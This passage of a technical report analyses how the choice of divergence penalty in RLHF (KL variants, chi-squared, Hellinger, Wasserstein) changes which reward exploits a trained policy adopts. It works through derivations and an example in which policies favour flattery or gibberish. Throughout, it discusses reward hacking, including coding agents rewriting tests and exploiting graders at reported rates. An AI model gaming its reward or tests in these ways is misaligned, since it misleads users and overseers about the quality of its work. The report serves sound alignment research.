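# How the choice of divergence penalty shapes the way a trained policy exploits its reward

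## What is an anchoring penalty, and when do two exploits differ in kind?

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) tunes a language model towards outputs that people prefer. People compare pairs of outputs, a second model (the reward model) learns to predict their choices, and a reinforcement-learning algorithm adjusts the language model so that its outputs score well. Developers tune image generators similarly, and they train agents in simulated environments using hand-written scoring rules. The score is a proxy for what the designers want, and optimising it hard enough tends to produce bad outputs that score well.

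The common safeguard is an anchoring penalty, a term that developers subtract from the score and that grows as the model departs from a fixed earlier version of itself. Most RLHF implementations measure the departure with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, as Lambert notes in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026). Other measures penalize the same departure by different amounts. The choice of measure may change which flaws in the score the model exploits, or only how heavily it exploits them.

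### The penalised objective

Call the model in training the policy, π, and treat it as a probability distribution over outputs y for a given prompt x. The reference policy, π_ref, is the fixed starting model, usually a version that has already learned from example answers; some papers call it the base policy. The proxy reward r̃ is the score that training maximises. The true reward r is the quality the designers care about, which they usually cannot measure during training. For each prompt, training looks for the policy that maximises

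$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\left[\tilde r(x,y)\right]\;-\;\beta\,D(\pi,\pi_{\text{ref}})$$

where D is a divergence, a number that is zero when the two distributions agree and positive otherwise. The penalty coefficient β sets how much the divergence counts against the reward. At β = 0 only the score matters, and as β grows the best policy moves back towards the reference.

Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, applied this objective to a 774-million-parameter version of GPT-2. They subtracted β log(π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)) from the reward of each sampled output, which averages out to subtracting β times a KL divergence. They used this penalty to preserve variety in the outputs and to keep the policy in the region where the reward model's scores are valid. In their style-writing tasks, the penalty also had to keep the text coherent and on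 topic, because labelers judged only style. Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, kept the first two reasons.

Those two reasons address different problems. *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (2022) points out that without a penalty, the optimal policy puts all its probability on the best-scoring text if there is only one. This would happen even with a perfect reward, so a loss of variety during reward training (diversity collapse) is not in itself evidence that the policy is exploiting the reward.

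The penalty is no longer universal. In *Lecture 10* of the course that accompanies the book, Lambert reports that the recipes for the GLM-5 and Kimi models leave out the KL penalty to a reference. He adds that verifiable rewards, such as an automatic check of a mathematical answer, are much less prone to over-optimisation than reward models. The choice of divergence therefore matters most where the score comes from a learned model or a rough hand-written formula.

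### Over-optimisation and reward exploitation

Stiennon and colleagues trained several summarisation policies against one reward model, each with a different β, and asked people to compare the results with human-written summaries. Light optimisation improved the summaries. With heavier optimisation, people liked them less even though the reward model's predicted preference stayed high, and eventually the model's scores were negatively correlated with human judgement. This pattern, in which true reward rises and then falls while the proxy reward keeps rising, is called over-optimisation.

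Because human labels are expensive, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, used a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of human labellers and treated its scores as the truth. They trained smaller proxy reward models on its labels, then optimised policies against the proxies. Under reinforcement learning, the gold score followed the curve d(a − b log d), where d is the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy and a and b are fitted constants. The curve rises, peaks and then falls as d increases.

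When Gao and colleagues varied β, the gold score depended only on how far the policy had drifted, so the penalty acted like stopping the training early. At a given drift, the penalty raised the proxy score but had no measurable effect on the gold score. If this held generally, an anchoring penalty would limit how far a policy drifts without changing the path it takes. But they tested only the KL penalty, in one setup, and warned that the result might be sensitive to their training settings.

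How far a policy can safely move from the reference depends on how much data was used to train the proxy. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, derived a limit on the achievable gain in true reward that grows as √min{log M, K}, where M is the number of human comparisons and K is the KL divergence allowed from the reference. They then trained proxies on 600 to 300,000 comparisons from a gold model with 70 billion parameters. With noiseless labels, the peak gain closely followed the square root of log M (R² of 0.97 to 0.99). Ten times the data therefore adds only a fixed amount to the KL divergence that the policy can safely use. Their tests selected or reweighted samples from the reference and did not train a policy.

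Over-optimisation describes a curve. To say that a particular policy has exploited its reward takes a threshold, and Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, supply one in two steps. A reward counts as a proxy only if it correlates positively with the true reward over the situations and actions that the reference policy visits. Reward hacking, the literature's name for reward exploitation, then occurs when a policy optimised for such a proxy earns less true reward than the reference does:

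$$J(\pi, r) < J(\pi_{\text{ref}}, r)$$

where J is the average reward a policy collects. The correlation condition rules out silly cases. If somebody trained a policy on the true reward with its sign flipped, true reward would fall, but nobody would say that a reasonable measure had broken down.

Their traffic simulator shows both steps. A few automated cars drive among human drivers, the true reward is low total commuting time, and the proxy is average speed. When the automated cars drive as people do, high average speed correlates well with low commuting time. Cars trained to maximise average speed block the motorway on-ramps. Traffic already on the motorway then flows freely and average speed rises, but the drivers on the ramps never get to work.

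Under this definition, a policy whose true reward has peaked and is falling is over-optimised, but it does not count as reward hacking while it still beats the reference. Later work has still adopted the definition, for example *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026). Here, an exploit means one particular kind of output or behaviour that the proxy overrates.

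### Ways to measure departure from the reference

Most candidate penalties start from the density ratio, t = π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x). If the reference produces an answer once in a thousand tries and the policy produces it once in ten, the ratio is 100. An answer the policy has almost stopped producing has a ratio near zero.

An f-divergence turns all these ratios into one number. Wu, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *f-Divergence Regularized RLHF*, give the standard definition: take a convex function f with f(1) = 0, apply it to the ratio of every output, and average over the reference's outputs,

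$$D_f(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}})=\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_{\text{ref}}}\left[f\!\left(\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}\right)\right]$$

The function f, the generator, is the whole difference between one member of the family and another.

| Divergence | Generator f(t) | Equivalent form |
|---|---|---|
| Reverse KL | t log t | average of log t over the policy's outputs |
| Forward KL | −log t | average of −log t over the reference's outputs |
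| Chi-squared | (t − 1)² | average of t − 1 over the policy's outputs |
| Squared Hellinger | (√t − 1)² | sum of (√π − √π_ref)² over all outputs |

The last column follows because weighting the reference's output probabilities by t gives the policy's. The average of t log t under the reference is therefore the average of log t under the policy. For chi-squared, the average of (t − 1)² under the reference equals the average of t² minus 1, which is the average of t under the policy minus 1. Some papers use longer generators. *EMA Policy Gradient* (2026) uses t log t − t + 1 for the reverse KL, but the extra terms cancel because t always averages to 1 under the reference.

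Reverse KL, the standard penalty, averages over the policy's outputs and is large when the policy puts probability on outputs that the reference hardly ever produces. Forward KL averages over the reference's outputs and is large when the policy gives little probability to outputs that the reference does produce. It becomes infinite if the policy gives any of them a probability of exactly zero. Reverse KL is usually called "mode-seeking" and forward KL "mass-covering". Chi-squared divergence grows with the square of the density ratio, while squared Hellinger distance never exceeds 2.

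Sources disagree on which KL divergence to call "reverse". This report follows Wu and colleagues and Lambert, who use the name for the divergence from policy to reference, KL(π‖π_ref). *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) calls the same quantity the forward KL. Readers can reliably tell which divergence is meant by checking which distribution the samples come from.

The Wasserstein distance stands outside this family. It starts from a cost c(y, y′) for turning one output into another, and asks for the cheapest way to rearrange the reference's probability into the policy's:

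$$W(\pi,\pi_{\text{ref}})=\min_{\gamma}\;\mathbb{E}_{(y,y')\sim\gamma}\left[c(y,y')\right]$$

Here γ ranges over all ways of pairing outputs of the policy with outputs of the reference so that each side keeps its own distribution. Suppose one policy shifts some probability from "big" to "large", and another shifts the same amount from "big" to "purple", which is as likely as "large" under the reference. Every f-divergence gives the two shifts the same value, since the probability ratios are the same. A Wasserstein distance whose cost function reflects meaning gives the first shift a small value and the second a large one. *Semantic-aware Wasserstein Policy Regularization for Large Language Model Alignment* (2026) builds a penalty on this idea, with a cost function defined on pairs of tokens, the word fragments from which a language model composes text.

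Whichever divergence developers choose, they must also choose what to compare. In a task with many steps, they can compare the actions that the two policies would take at each step. Or they can compare occupancy measures. The occupancy measure of a policy is how often it visits each situation s and takes each action a over a whole run, with later steps counting for less:

$$\mu_\pi(s,a)=(1-\gamma)\,\mathbb{E}_\pi\left[\sum_{k=0}^{\infty}\gamma^{k}\,\mathbf{1}\{s_k=s,\;a_k=a\}\right]$$

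where γ is now a discount factor between 0 and 1. For a chatbot that answers a single prompt, with the whole answer as one action, the two comparisons coincide. For an agent that acts over many steps they can differ a great deal.

### Four properties of an exploit

To say that two penalties lead to different kinds of exploit, we need a way to tell the kinds apart. Existing classifications mostly sort exploits by where they act. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey, distinguishes exploits of surface features (long answers, flattery), hidden shortcuts such as made-up reasoning, and tampering with the tests or logs used to check the work. This scheme is useful to auditors but less useful here, because no divergence contains a term for where an exploit acts. Divergences depend on probabilities and, in the Wasserstein case, transport costs, so a change of penalty is most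 likely to affect properties of exploits that depend on those quantities.

One such property is how rare the exploit is under the reference. Lambert mentions policies that repeat rare tokens because a quirk of the reward model's training gives those tokens high scores. The reference would almost never produce such outputs, but it quite often produces long-winded, confident answers, which a reward model can also overrate. Any particular long text has a tiny probability, so it makes sense to measure the reference's total probability for all outputs that share the exploit.

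Exploits also differ in how concentrated they are. Stiennon and colleagues published summaries from a policy that they had deliberately over-optimised. The Reddit posts covered topics as varied as a gymnastics hobby, a broken fridge and a roommate's rent, but nearly every summary followed one misspelt template, in which somebody "stubbornly" does something "despite tried reasonable compromise offer???" and the text ends by begging for help. Each summary still carried the rough gist of its post. A policy that padded every answer in a different way could lose as much quality without using a template. Counting distinct templates among the exploiting outputs, or measuring their entropy, would separate the two cases.

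Exploits also differ in how far their content is from that of normal outputs. The summarisers that Ziegler and colleagues trained became what they called "smart copiers", which lifted whole sentences from the article and skipped the irrelevant opening. Labelers preferred these summaries even to the human-written ones, perhaps because copied text is quick to check for accuracy. Ziegler and colleagues say only that this may have been an exploit, but if it was, it consisted entirely of ordinary prose. Answers that switch language halfway, another of Lambert's examples, are much further from normal outputs. Distance in content does not always match rarity. A misspelt word is improbable but changes nothing in the meaning, while a refusal to answer a harmless question may be fairly probable under the reference and still be nothing like a normal answer.

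Last, an exploit may be visible in a single step or only over a whole run. Laidlaw and colleagues use a simulator of patients with type 1 diabetes in which the policy doses insulin and the proxy puts weight on the insulin's price. In their example, the policy tends to give slightly less insulin than the reference. The two are hard to tell apart at any one step, but over the run the patient's glucose ends up far outside the healthy range. By contrast, when a coding agent rewrites the test it is supposed to pass, that one action is enough to reveal the exploit.

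### Form against amount

Most published measurements cover how often exploits occur or how much they reduce true reward, rather than how they differ in kind. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (2026) compares two related language models, DeepSeek-V3 and DeepSeek-R1-Zero, on identical tool-use tasks. According to *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of evaluation failures, the exploit rate was 0.6% for V3 and 13.9% for R1-Zero, which had more reinforcement learning. The survey also warns against pooling distinct mechanisms of reward hacking into one rate. That matters here because a penalty that halved the rate might have halved every kind of exploit, or removed one kind and left another untouched.

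The exploit rate can even fall without the policy learning anything useful. In coding trials in *The Persona Hierarchy Model* (2026), a policy trained without regularisation exploited the grader in 49.8% of cases when tested with the system prompt used in training. A heavier KL penalty reduced hacking mostly by stopping the policy from changing, and the policy's accuracy stayed within 3 points of the untrained model's.

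This makes penalties hard to compare. The same β can exert different pressure under two divergences, and it doesn't guarantee the same drift even under one. Ziegler and colleagues found that runs with equal β and different random seeds could end at quite different KL values, and in some experiments they adjusted β during training to hit a target. Matching policies on KL doesn't fully solve the problem either. Gao and colleagues compared reinforcement learning with best-of-n sampling, which draws n outputs and keeps the one with the highest score, and found that reinforcement learning used far more KL for the same optimisation. The two methods looked more alike when plotted against the proxy reward they had reached. Changing the divergence while keeping β fixed therefore probably changes the amount of optimisation too, so an exploit that appears under only one penalty may be one that the other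 policy had not drifted far enough to reach.

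## What does the best policy look like under each penalty?

Learning rates, stopping times and chance all affect the results of training runs, which makes it hard to isolate the effect of the penalty. We can avoid this problem by comparing the policies that maximise each penalised objective, which we can write down exactly for an f-divergence with a smooth generator. Training would reach these policies given unlimited computation and a model flexible enough to represent any distribution over outputs. If two of them earn the same average proxy reward through different exploits, then the choice of penalty affects the form of exploitation as well as the amount.

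### Deriving the optimum

Fix one prompt, and write R(y) for the proxy reward of output y and t(y) for its density ratio. The policy gives y the probability π_ref(y)t(y), so the objective becomes

$$\sum_y \pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\,\Big[\,t(y)\,R(y)-\beta f\big(t(y)\big)\Big]$$

No ratio may be negative, and the probabilities must sum to 1. The second condition ties the outputs together, since more probability for one means less for the others. A Lagrange multiplier λ removes the tie by putting a price on probability. Each ratio then maximises tR(y) − βf(t) − λt on its own, and we adjust the price until the probabilities sum to 1. Setting the derivative to zero gives

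$$R(y)-\lambda=\beta f'\big(t(y)\big)$$

The left side is what y earns above the price. The right side is the marginal penalty, meaning the extra penalty for raising the ratio slightly. Because f is convex, the marginal penalty rises with the ratio, and the best ratio lies where the two sides meet:

$$t^*(y)=\max\left\{0,\;(f')^{-1}\!\left(\frac{R(y)-\lambda}{\beta}\right)\right\}$$

The cut-off at zero matters only if the slope f′ stays finite as the ratio approaches zero. In that case, the best policy gives zero probability to any output with a low enough score. Wu and colleagues prove the formula without the cut-off for generators whose slope is undefined at zero, which include both KL divergences. The slope of the squared Hellinger generator also goes to minus infinity as the ratio approaches zero. The chi-squared slope is −2 at zero, so chi-squared is the only one of the four penalties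 that needs the cut-off.

A higher normalizing constant lowers the ratios, so only one value makes the probabilities sum to 1. When there are few options, a computer can find that value directly. *Delayed Heuristic-Behavior-Target Coupling for Off-Policy Reinforcement Learning in Inventory Control* (Li, Cheng and Han, 2026) does this for a stock-ordering policy with 81 possible actions, using bisection, which repeatedly halves the interval containing the answer. A language model has too many possible outputs to list, so training has to approach the optimum by sampling.

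Adding the same constant to every score raises λ by that constant and leaves the policy unchanged, as Wu and colleagues also prove. This is convenient because a reward model trained on comparisons learns only differences between scores, so its zero point is arbitrary. But multiplying every score by ten has the same effect as dividing β by ten, so a value of β means little unless we also know the scale of the reward.

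The derivation assumes a penalty on the whole output. Many recent systems penalise each token separately, and *EMA Policy Gradient* shows that this gives different gradients. A token-level penalty leaves out a term that a whole-output penalty includes in each token's gradient, which is the divergence of all the tokens that follow it.

### The four special cases

Putting each generator into the formula gives four differently shaped curves.

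| Penalty | Slope f′(t) | Best density ratio |
|---|---|---|
| Chi-squared | 2(t − 1) | 1 + (R − λ)/(2β), or zero if that is negative |
| Reverse KL | log t + 1 | exp(R/β)/Z |
| Squared Hellinger | 1 − 1/√t | β²/(Λ − R)² |
| Forward KL | −1/t | β/(Λ − R) |

The constants Z and Λ make the probabilities sum to 1, and Λ is always greater than the highest reward. For forward KL, Λ equals λ, and for squared Hellinger it equals λ + β.

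Under reverse KL, each extra point of reward multiplies an output's probability relative to the reference by exp(1/β), a form statisticians call an exponential tilt. In *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*, GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025) consider two outputs that are equally likely under the reference and differ by 0.1 in reward. At β = 0.001, which they describe as commonly used, the higher-reward output becomes more than 10⁴³ times as likely as the other.

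*RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* interprets the tilt as an update of beliefs. The reference policy is the prior, exp(R/β) is the evidence, and the best policy is the posterior. In the wording of *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023), the reward specifies the log likelihood, and a strong penalty makes the update modest. The proof is short, and *Agentic Monte Carlo* (2026) gives it for whole runs of an agent. Call the tilted distribution π* and use it to rewrite the reference policy inside the KL term. The objective becomes

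$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[R]-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}})=\beta\log Z-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi^*)$$

Z does not depend on π, so the objective is highest when the last term is zero, which happens only when π equals π*.

On the Bayesian reading, training can fail because the posterior is a bad target, which happens when the reward doesn't match what people want, or because training approximates a good target badly. If an exploit is common in the posterior, the problem is the target, and better optimisation will only bring the policy closer to that target.

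The Bayesian interpretation also covers strict filters. Suppose the evidence is 0 for any text that contains a curse and 1 for all others. The posterior then gives zero probability to texts with curses and keeps the relative probabilities of the rest. If acceptable texts score 1 and unacceptable ones score 0, an exponential tilt approaches this filter as β shrinks towards zero.

Forward KL gives a different family of distributions, in which the ratio of the policy's probability to the reference's is β/(Λ − R). This ratio rises slowly while the score R is well below Λ and very fast as R approaches Λ. GX-Chen and colleagues derive this formula and note that it has no closed form, because Λ has to be found numerically. Squared Hellinger gives the square of a similar fraction. It never removes an output that the reference can produce. If an output had zero probability, moving a small amount ε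 to it would reduce the penalty in proportion to √ε, while any loss of reward would be proportional only to ε.

Under the chi-squared penalty, the ratio of an output's probability under the best policy to its probability under the reference policy increases linearly with reward, down to a cut-off where the probability is zero. If no output reaches the cut-off, λ is the average reward under the reference policy, so outputs that score above that average gain probability and those below it lose probability.

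All four belong to one family. Li, Oh and Li (2025), in *General Exploratory Bonus for Optimistic Exploration in RLHF*, use the α-divergences, which include both KLs and Hellinger for α between 0 and 1. Extending the range to α = 2 brings in chi-squared. With the generators scaled to have the same curvature at t = 1, the best ratio is

$$t^*(y)=\left[\,1+(\alpha-1)\,\frac{R(y)-\lambda}{\beta}\right]^{1/(\alpha-1)}$$

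again with a cut-off at zero where α is above 1. Setting α = 2 gives the chi-squared line, α = ½ gives Hellinger and α = 0 gives forward KL. As α approaches 1 the expression turns into the exponential of reverse KL. Hellinger therefore sits between the two KLs. Li, Oh and Li write the optimum with a normaliser that divides the ratio, where the formula above subtracts λ inside the brackets. At a given β, dividing gives the right policy for reverse KL but not, in general, for the others.

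### What all f-divergences have in common

The slope f′ increases with t, so its inverse increases too. A higher proxy reward therefore gives a higher density ratio, except where the chi-squared cut-off holds both ratios at zero. The outputs that gain most relative to the reference are therefore the same under every f-divergence. The formula does not include the true reward, so no f-divergence can selectively suppress exploits. A worthless answer and an excellent answer that both have a proxy reward of 3 get the same ratio.

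The penalties differ in how steeply the ratio rises. Differentiating the condition for the optimum, with λ held fixed, gives the proportional gain from a small increase in score:

$$\frac{d\log t}{dR}=\frac{1}{\beta\,t\,f''(t)}$$

Under reverse KL, a small increase in an output's reward raises its ratio t at a proportional rate of 1/β, whatever the ratio already is. Under chi-squared the rate is 1/(2βt), so an output that has already gained a lot gains proportionally less from the next increase in reward. The rate is 2√t/β for Hellinger and t/β for forward KL, so under both it grows with the ratio. Wu and colleagues point out that the same rate determines how strongly errors in an estimated reward, including exploits, affect the policy. Their bounds on the reward a learner loses through such errors contain a constant equal to the largest value of 1/(t f″(t)). This constant is exactly 1 for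 reverse KL and at least 1 for forward KL, so their guarantees are looser for forward KL.

These differences vanish when β is large. Every ratio is then close to 1, and all four curves reduce to the same straight line,

$$t^*(y)\approx 1+\frac{R(y)-\mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\text{ref}}}[R]}{\beta f''(1)}$$

where f″(1) is 2 for chi-squared, 1 for both KLs and ½ for squared Hellinger. After rescaling β to allow for f″(1), a policy that stays very close to its reference looks nearly the same under any of these penalties. The choice of divergence can affect the form of exploitation only once some outputs have become much more or much less likely than they were.

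Two outputs with equal scores also keep their reference odds, because an output's ratio depends only on its score and on constants shared by all outputs. If flattery is a hundred times as likely as gibberish under the reference, and the proxy scores both the same, flattery is also a hundred times as likely under the best policy, whatever the value of β. GX-Chen and colleagues state this result for both KLs and illustrate it with a small simulation in which training never made the initially rarer of two equally rewarded answers the more likely one.

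They give mathematics training as an example, since every correct answer usually scores 1. The same argument applies to cheating. If a coding task gives full marks to any program that passes the tests, every trick that passes them gets the same score. The optimal policy's most common trick is then the one the reference was already most likely to produce, and switching to another f-divergence will not change that. A Wasserstein penalty might, because it also depends on how far each output is from the outputs the reference normally produces.

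The rule has two exceptions. Under chi-squared, two low-scoring outputs may both fall below the cut-off and get zero probability, so there are no odds between them to preserve. The other exception is outputs that the reference never produces. The penalty for using them is infinite under reverse KL and chi-squared, but forward KL does not penalize them directly, because it averages over the reference's outputs. GX-Chen and colleagues show that the best policy under forward KL can therefore use such an output if it scores higher than anything the reference produces and β is small enough. If several such outputs tie for the highest score, the objective does not determine how to divide probability among them. The squared Hellinger penalty for these outputs is finite, so the same can happen under it. A standard language model gives every string some probability, so this exception is mostly theoretical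 for language models.

### A worked example

The numbers in this example are invented, and the calculations are our own. Suppose a chatbot's possible answers fall into three groups. The reference policy gives ordinary answers with probability 0.90, flattery with probability 0.099 and gibberish with probability 0.001. The proxy reward is 0 for ordinary answers, 1 for flattery and 3 for gibberish, because a certain kind of nonsense triggers a flaw in the reward model. The reference policy's average proxy reward is therefore 0.102. For each penalty, we choose β so that the best policy has an average proxy reward of exactly 1.

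Reverse KL is the easiest to solve by hand:

1. Let u = exp(1/β). Before normalising, the three groups have weights 0.9, 0.099u and 0.001u³.
2. An average reward of 1 means that the reward-weighted sum equals the plain sum: 0.099u + 0.003u³ = 0.9 + 0.099u + 0.001u³.
3. The flattery terms cancel, leaving 0.002u³ = 0.9. So u³ = 450, u ≈ 7.66 and β = 1/log u ≈ 0.49.
4. The weights are then 0.900, 0.759 and 0.450, which sum to 2.109. Dividing by the sum gives 42.7% ordinary answers, 36.0% flattery and 21.3% gibberish.

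The derivation for each of the other penalties follows the same steps with that penalty's formula. The last column of the table gives the break-even score, the score at which an output would keep its reference probability.

| Policy | β | Ordinary | Flattery | Gibberish | Break-even score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference | – | 90.0% | 9.9% | 0.1% | – |
| Chi-squared | 0.054 | 5.5% | 91.7% | 2.8% | 0.10 |
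| Reverse KL | 0.49 | 42.7% | 36.0% | 21.3% | 0.37 |
| Squared Hellinger | 2.52 | 57.6% | 13.6% | 28.8% | 0.63 |
| Forward KL | 2.01 | 60.1% | 9.9% | 30.0% | 1.00 |

All four policies earn the same proxy reward, but in different ways. The chi-squared policy flatters in more than nine answers out of ten and rarely writes gibberish. The forward KL policy flatters no more often than the reference did, but writes gibberish in three answers out of ten. In this example, the penalty affects whether the policy favours an exploit that was common or rare under the reference.

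The cause is the shape of the curve between the lowest and the highest score. Ordinary answers score one point below the target average and gibberish scores two points above it, so ordinary answers must be exactly twice as common as gibberish in every trained policy. This makes the density ratio of gibberish 450 times that of ordinary answers under every penalty. The penalty changes only the ratio for flattery relative to ordinary answers. Under chi-squared the curve is a straight line, which rises a third of the way by flattery's score of 1, so the ratio for flattery is about 151 times that of ordinary answers. The other curves rise later, so the same figure is 7.7 under reverse KL, 2.1 under Hellinger and 1.5 under forward KL.

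Under chi-squared, the break-even score is the reference's average reward, 0.102. Flattery easily exceeds it and so gains probability. Under forward KL, the break-even score is the trained policy's own average reward, which flattery only matches, so it gains no probability. This threshold follows from t = β/(Λ − R). Multiplying both sides by Λ − R and averaging over the reference gives β = Λ − E_π[R], so the ratio t equals 1 exactly where R equals the policy's average.

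The example also shows how a trained policy can give answers that the reference never gives. If we add a fourth kind of answer that scores 4 and has a reference probability of zero, and train with forward KL at β = 2, Λ must be at least 4. At Λ = 4, the three original groups get 2 × (0.9/4 + 0.099/3 + 0.001/1), or 51.8% of the probability. The remaining 48.2% goes to the fourth kind of answer.

### Why equal coefficients are not comparable

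The four values of β in the table range from 0.054 to 2.52. Somebody who kept β at 0.5 and changed only the divergence would get very different amounts of optimisation:

| Penalty at β = 0.5 | Average proxy reward | Gibberish |
|---|---|---|
| Chi-squared | 0.20 | 0.4% |
| Reverse KL | 0.95 | 19.8% |
| Forward KL | 2.50 | 82.5% |
| Squared Hellinger | 2.91 | 96.9% |

This comparison, in which Hellinger seems to produce almost five times as much gibberish as reverse KL, greatly exaggerates the effect of the divergence on form. With the average proxy reward held at 1, the shares of gibberish were 28.8% for Hellinger and 21.3% for reverse KL.

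Part of the mismatch comes from convention. For example, some papers put a factor of ½ in front of the squared Hellinger distance, which doubles the β needed for the same policy. Rescaling the generators to the same curvature at t = 1 removes such differences, and the coefficients in the worked example become 0.11 for chi-squared, 0.49 for reverse KL, 1.26 for Hellinger and 2.01 for forward KL. They still differ by a factor of about 18. The remaining gap comes from the different shapes of the curves, so no fixed conversion between coefficients can remove it at every level of optimisation.

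Matching policies on proxy reward avoids this problem, but it is not the only reasonable choice. The policies in the worked example differ in their reverse KL from the reference: 1.29 for the reverse KL policy, 1.42 for Hellinger, 1.47 for forward KL and 1.98 for chi-squared. The reverse KL policy has the lowest value because it is defined as the policy that reaches the given reward with the least reverse KL. Each of the other policies is likewise the closest to the reference by its own divergence. Matching policies on reverse KL therefore favours the reverse KL policy.

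The coefficient can also change which exploit dominates when the divergence stays the same. Under reverse KL, a common output a and a rarer, better-scoring output b are equally likely in the best policy when

$$\beta=\frac{R(b)-R(a)}{\log\left(\dfrac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(b)}\right)}$$

GX-Chen and colleagues, who use this rule to study when a policy keeps several good answers, tested it in a small simulation with two high-scoring peaks. Their rewards were 0.75 and 1, and the better peak was rarer under the reference. The rule predicted a switch at β ≈ 0.132, and the trained policy's preference changed between β = 0.15 and β = 0.10. In the chatbot example, the rule predicts a switch from flattery to gibberish at β ≈ 0.435, only about 11% below the value in the table. A small reduction in β can therefore replace a common exploit with a rare one, so a study that compares divergences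 at a single β may miss a nearby switch.

### Which penalty does least harm?

Which penalty leads to the least harm depends on the true reward, which does not appear in any of the formulas. Suppose an ordinary answer does no harm, a flattering answer does the user 1 unit of harm, and gibberish does 10. At a matched proxy reward of 1, the average harm is 1.19 under chi-squared, 2.49 under reverse KL, 3.02 under Hellinger and 3.10 under forward KL. Now suppose gibberish does only 1 unit of harm, because users recognise it at once and ask again. The order reverses, with an average harm of 0.94 under chi-squared, 0.57 under reverse KL, 0.42 under Hellinger and 0.40 under forward KL.

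When gibberish is three times as harmful as flattery, harm is proportional to the proxy reward, and all four policies do the same damage. The chi-squared policy does the least harm above that ratio, and the forward KL policy does the least below it. The forward KL policy would probably be the less harmful choice for a chatbot whose developers filter out incoherent text before anybody reads it. The chi-squared policy might be better for an agent that carries out its own output as commands, since one nonsensical command could do more damage than many flattering remarks.

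## Do the labels "mode-seeking" and "mass-covering" predict what a policy settles on?

The chatbot example gives some reason to doubt the labels. At a matched proxy reward, the "mode-seeking" reverse-KL penalty spread the policy more evenly over the three kinds of answer than the "mass-covering" forward-KL penalty did. The labels describe a real effect in a different problem, and they apply to reward training only under certain conditions.

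### Where the labels come from

Statisticians often approximate a complicated distribution p with a simpler one, q, by minimising a KL divergence between the two. Suppose p is an equal mixture of two bell curves with standard deviation 1, centred at −3 and 3, and q must be a single bell curve. No single bell curve fits p well, so the best q depends on which errors the divergence penalises most.

Reverse KL, KL(q‖p), is large when q puts probability where p has little, such as between the peaks. The best q therefore covers only one peak, which leaves a divergence of about log 2, or 0.69. Forward KL, KL(p‖q), averages over samples from p, which come from both peaks, so q has to cover both. The best q matches p's mean of 0 and its standard deviation of about 3.2. At the midpoint, where p has almost no density, q's density is about 28 times p's.

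Both results depend on q being too simple to match p. GX-Chen and colleagues repeat the exercise with a q that can give every outcome its own probability. Minimizing either divergence then brings it to zero, which happens only when q equals p, so both fits recover both peaks.

### Why a penalty is a different problem

In the textbook problem, the divergence measures the distance to the target, whereas an anchoring penalty measures the distance to the reference policy. The target is then the distribution that maximises reward minus penalty, so switching from reverse to forward KL changes the target. As the previous section showed, the target under reverse KL is an exponential tilt of the reference, while under forward KL its ratio to the reference has the form β/(Λ − R). Either target can have one peak or several, and a flexible enough policy can match either.

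Under a reverse-KL penalty, some of the textbook intuition survives. Raising the penalised objective lowers KL(π‖π\*), where π\* is the tilted target, so training really is a reverse-KL fit. GX-Chen and colleagues prove that the forward-KL penalty has no matching property. Suppose that raising the penalised objective were equivalent to lowering KL(h‖π) for some fixed target h. A small increase in π(y) changes the objective at the rate R(y) + βπ_ref(y)/π(y), and it lowers KL(h‖π) at the rate h(y)/π(y). The two rates may differ by a positive factor c and, because probabilities sum to 1, by a constant k shared by all outputs. Equating them and multiplying by π(y) gives

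$$h(y)=c\,\beta\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)+\big(c\,R(y)+k\big)\,\pi(y)$$

The second term contains the policy, so unless every output has the same reward, h changes whenever the policy does, and no fixed target exists. Truly fitting the policy to the tilted target with forward KL would mean training it to imitate samples from that target. GX-Chen and colleagues suggest that some methods approximate this by keeping a model's high-scoring answers and training on them.

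On this account, the number of peaks that survive depends mainly on β, the differences in reward and the odds under the reference. In the previous section, a reward gap of 0.1 at β = 0.001 gave a factor of about 2.6 × 10⁴³, which leaves the target with a single peak. A policy that collapses onto that peak has optimized the objective it was given. In the two-peak simulation, both peaks survive under reverse KL, the supposedly mode-seeking penalty, when β is near the switching point of about 0.132. Forward KL kept both peaks at some values of β and not at others.

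Their remedy, Mode Anchored Reward Augmentation (MARA), changes the reward and leaves the penalty alone. Among the sampled answers that score above a threshold, it picks the one the reference finds most likely, z. Every answer y above the threshold then receives the score

$$R(z)+\beta\left[\log\pi_{\text{ref}}(z)-\log\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\right]$$

The bracket cancels the higher probability that the reference policy gives to common answers, so under reverse KL the best policy gives all answers above the threshold the same probability.

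GX-Chen and colleagues tested this on Qwen2.5-3B by asking it for a random integer that was either 1 or 2 and rewarding both equally. With an ordinary KL penalty, all but one of the runs, across a range of β values and random seeds, settled on only one of the two numbers. With MARA, many runs produced both about equally often. They then trained Qwen3-1.7B on open-ended chat prompts and counted how many distinct answers it gave in ten tries. The count was 4.01 before training and 3.96 after training with GRPO (group relative policy optimization), which scores each answer against others sampled for the same prompt. With MARA, it was 4.14 using reverse KL and 4.62 using forward KL. The standard errors were about 0.25, so only the forward-KL gain is likely to be more than noise.

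MARA is risky when the reward model is flawed, because it gives the largest bonus to the rarest answers above the threshold. If the reward model overrates some rare kind of nonsense, MARA will make each string of that kind as likely as the best ordinary answer, and there may be many such strings. This may not have happened in the chat trial, since a second reward model not used in training also scored MARA's answers higher, but two reward models can make the same errors.

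### When every accepted answer scores 1

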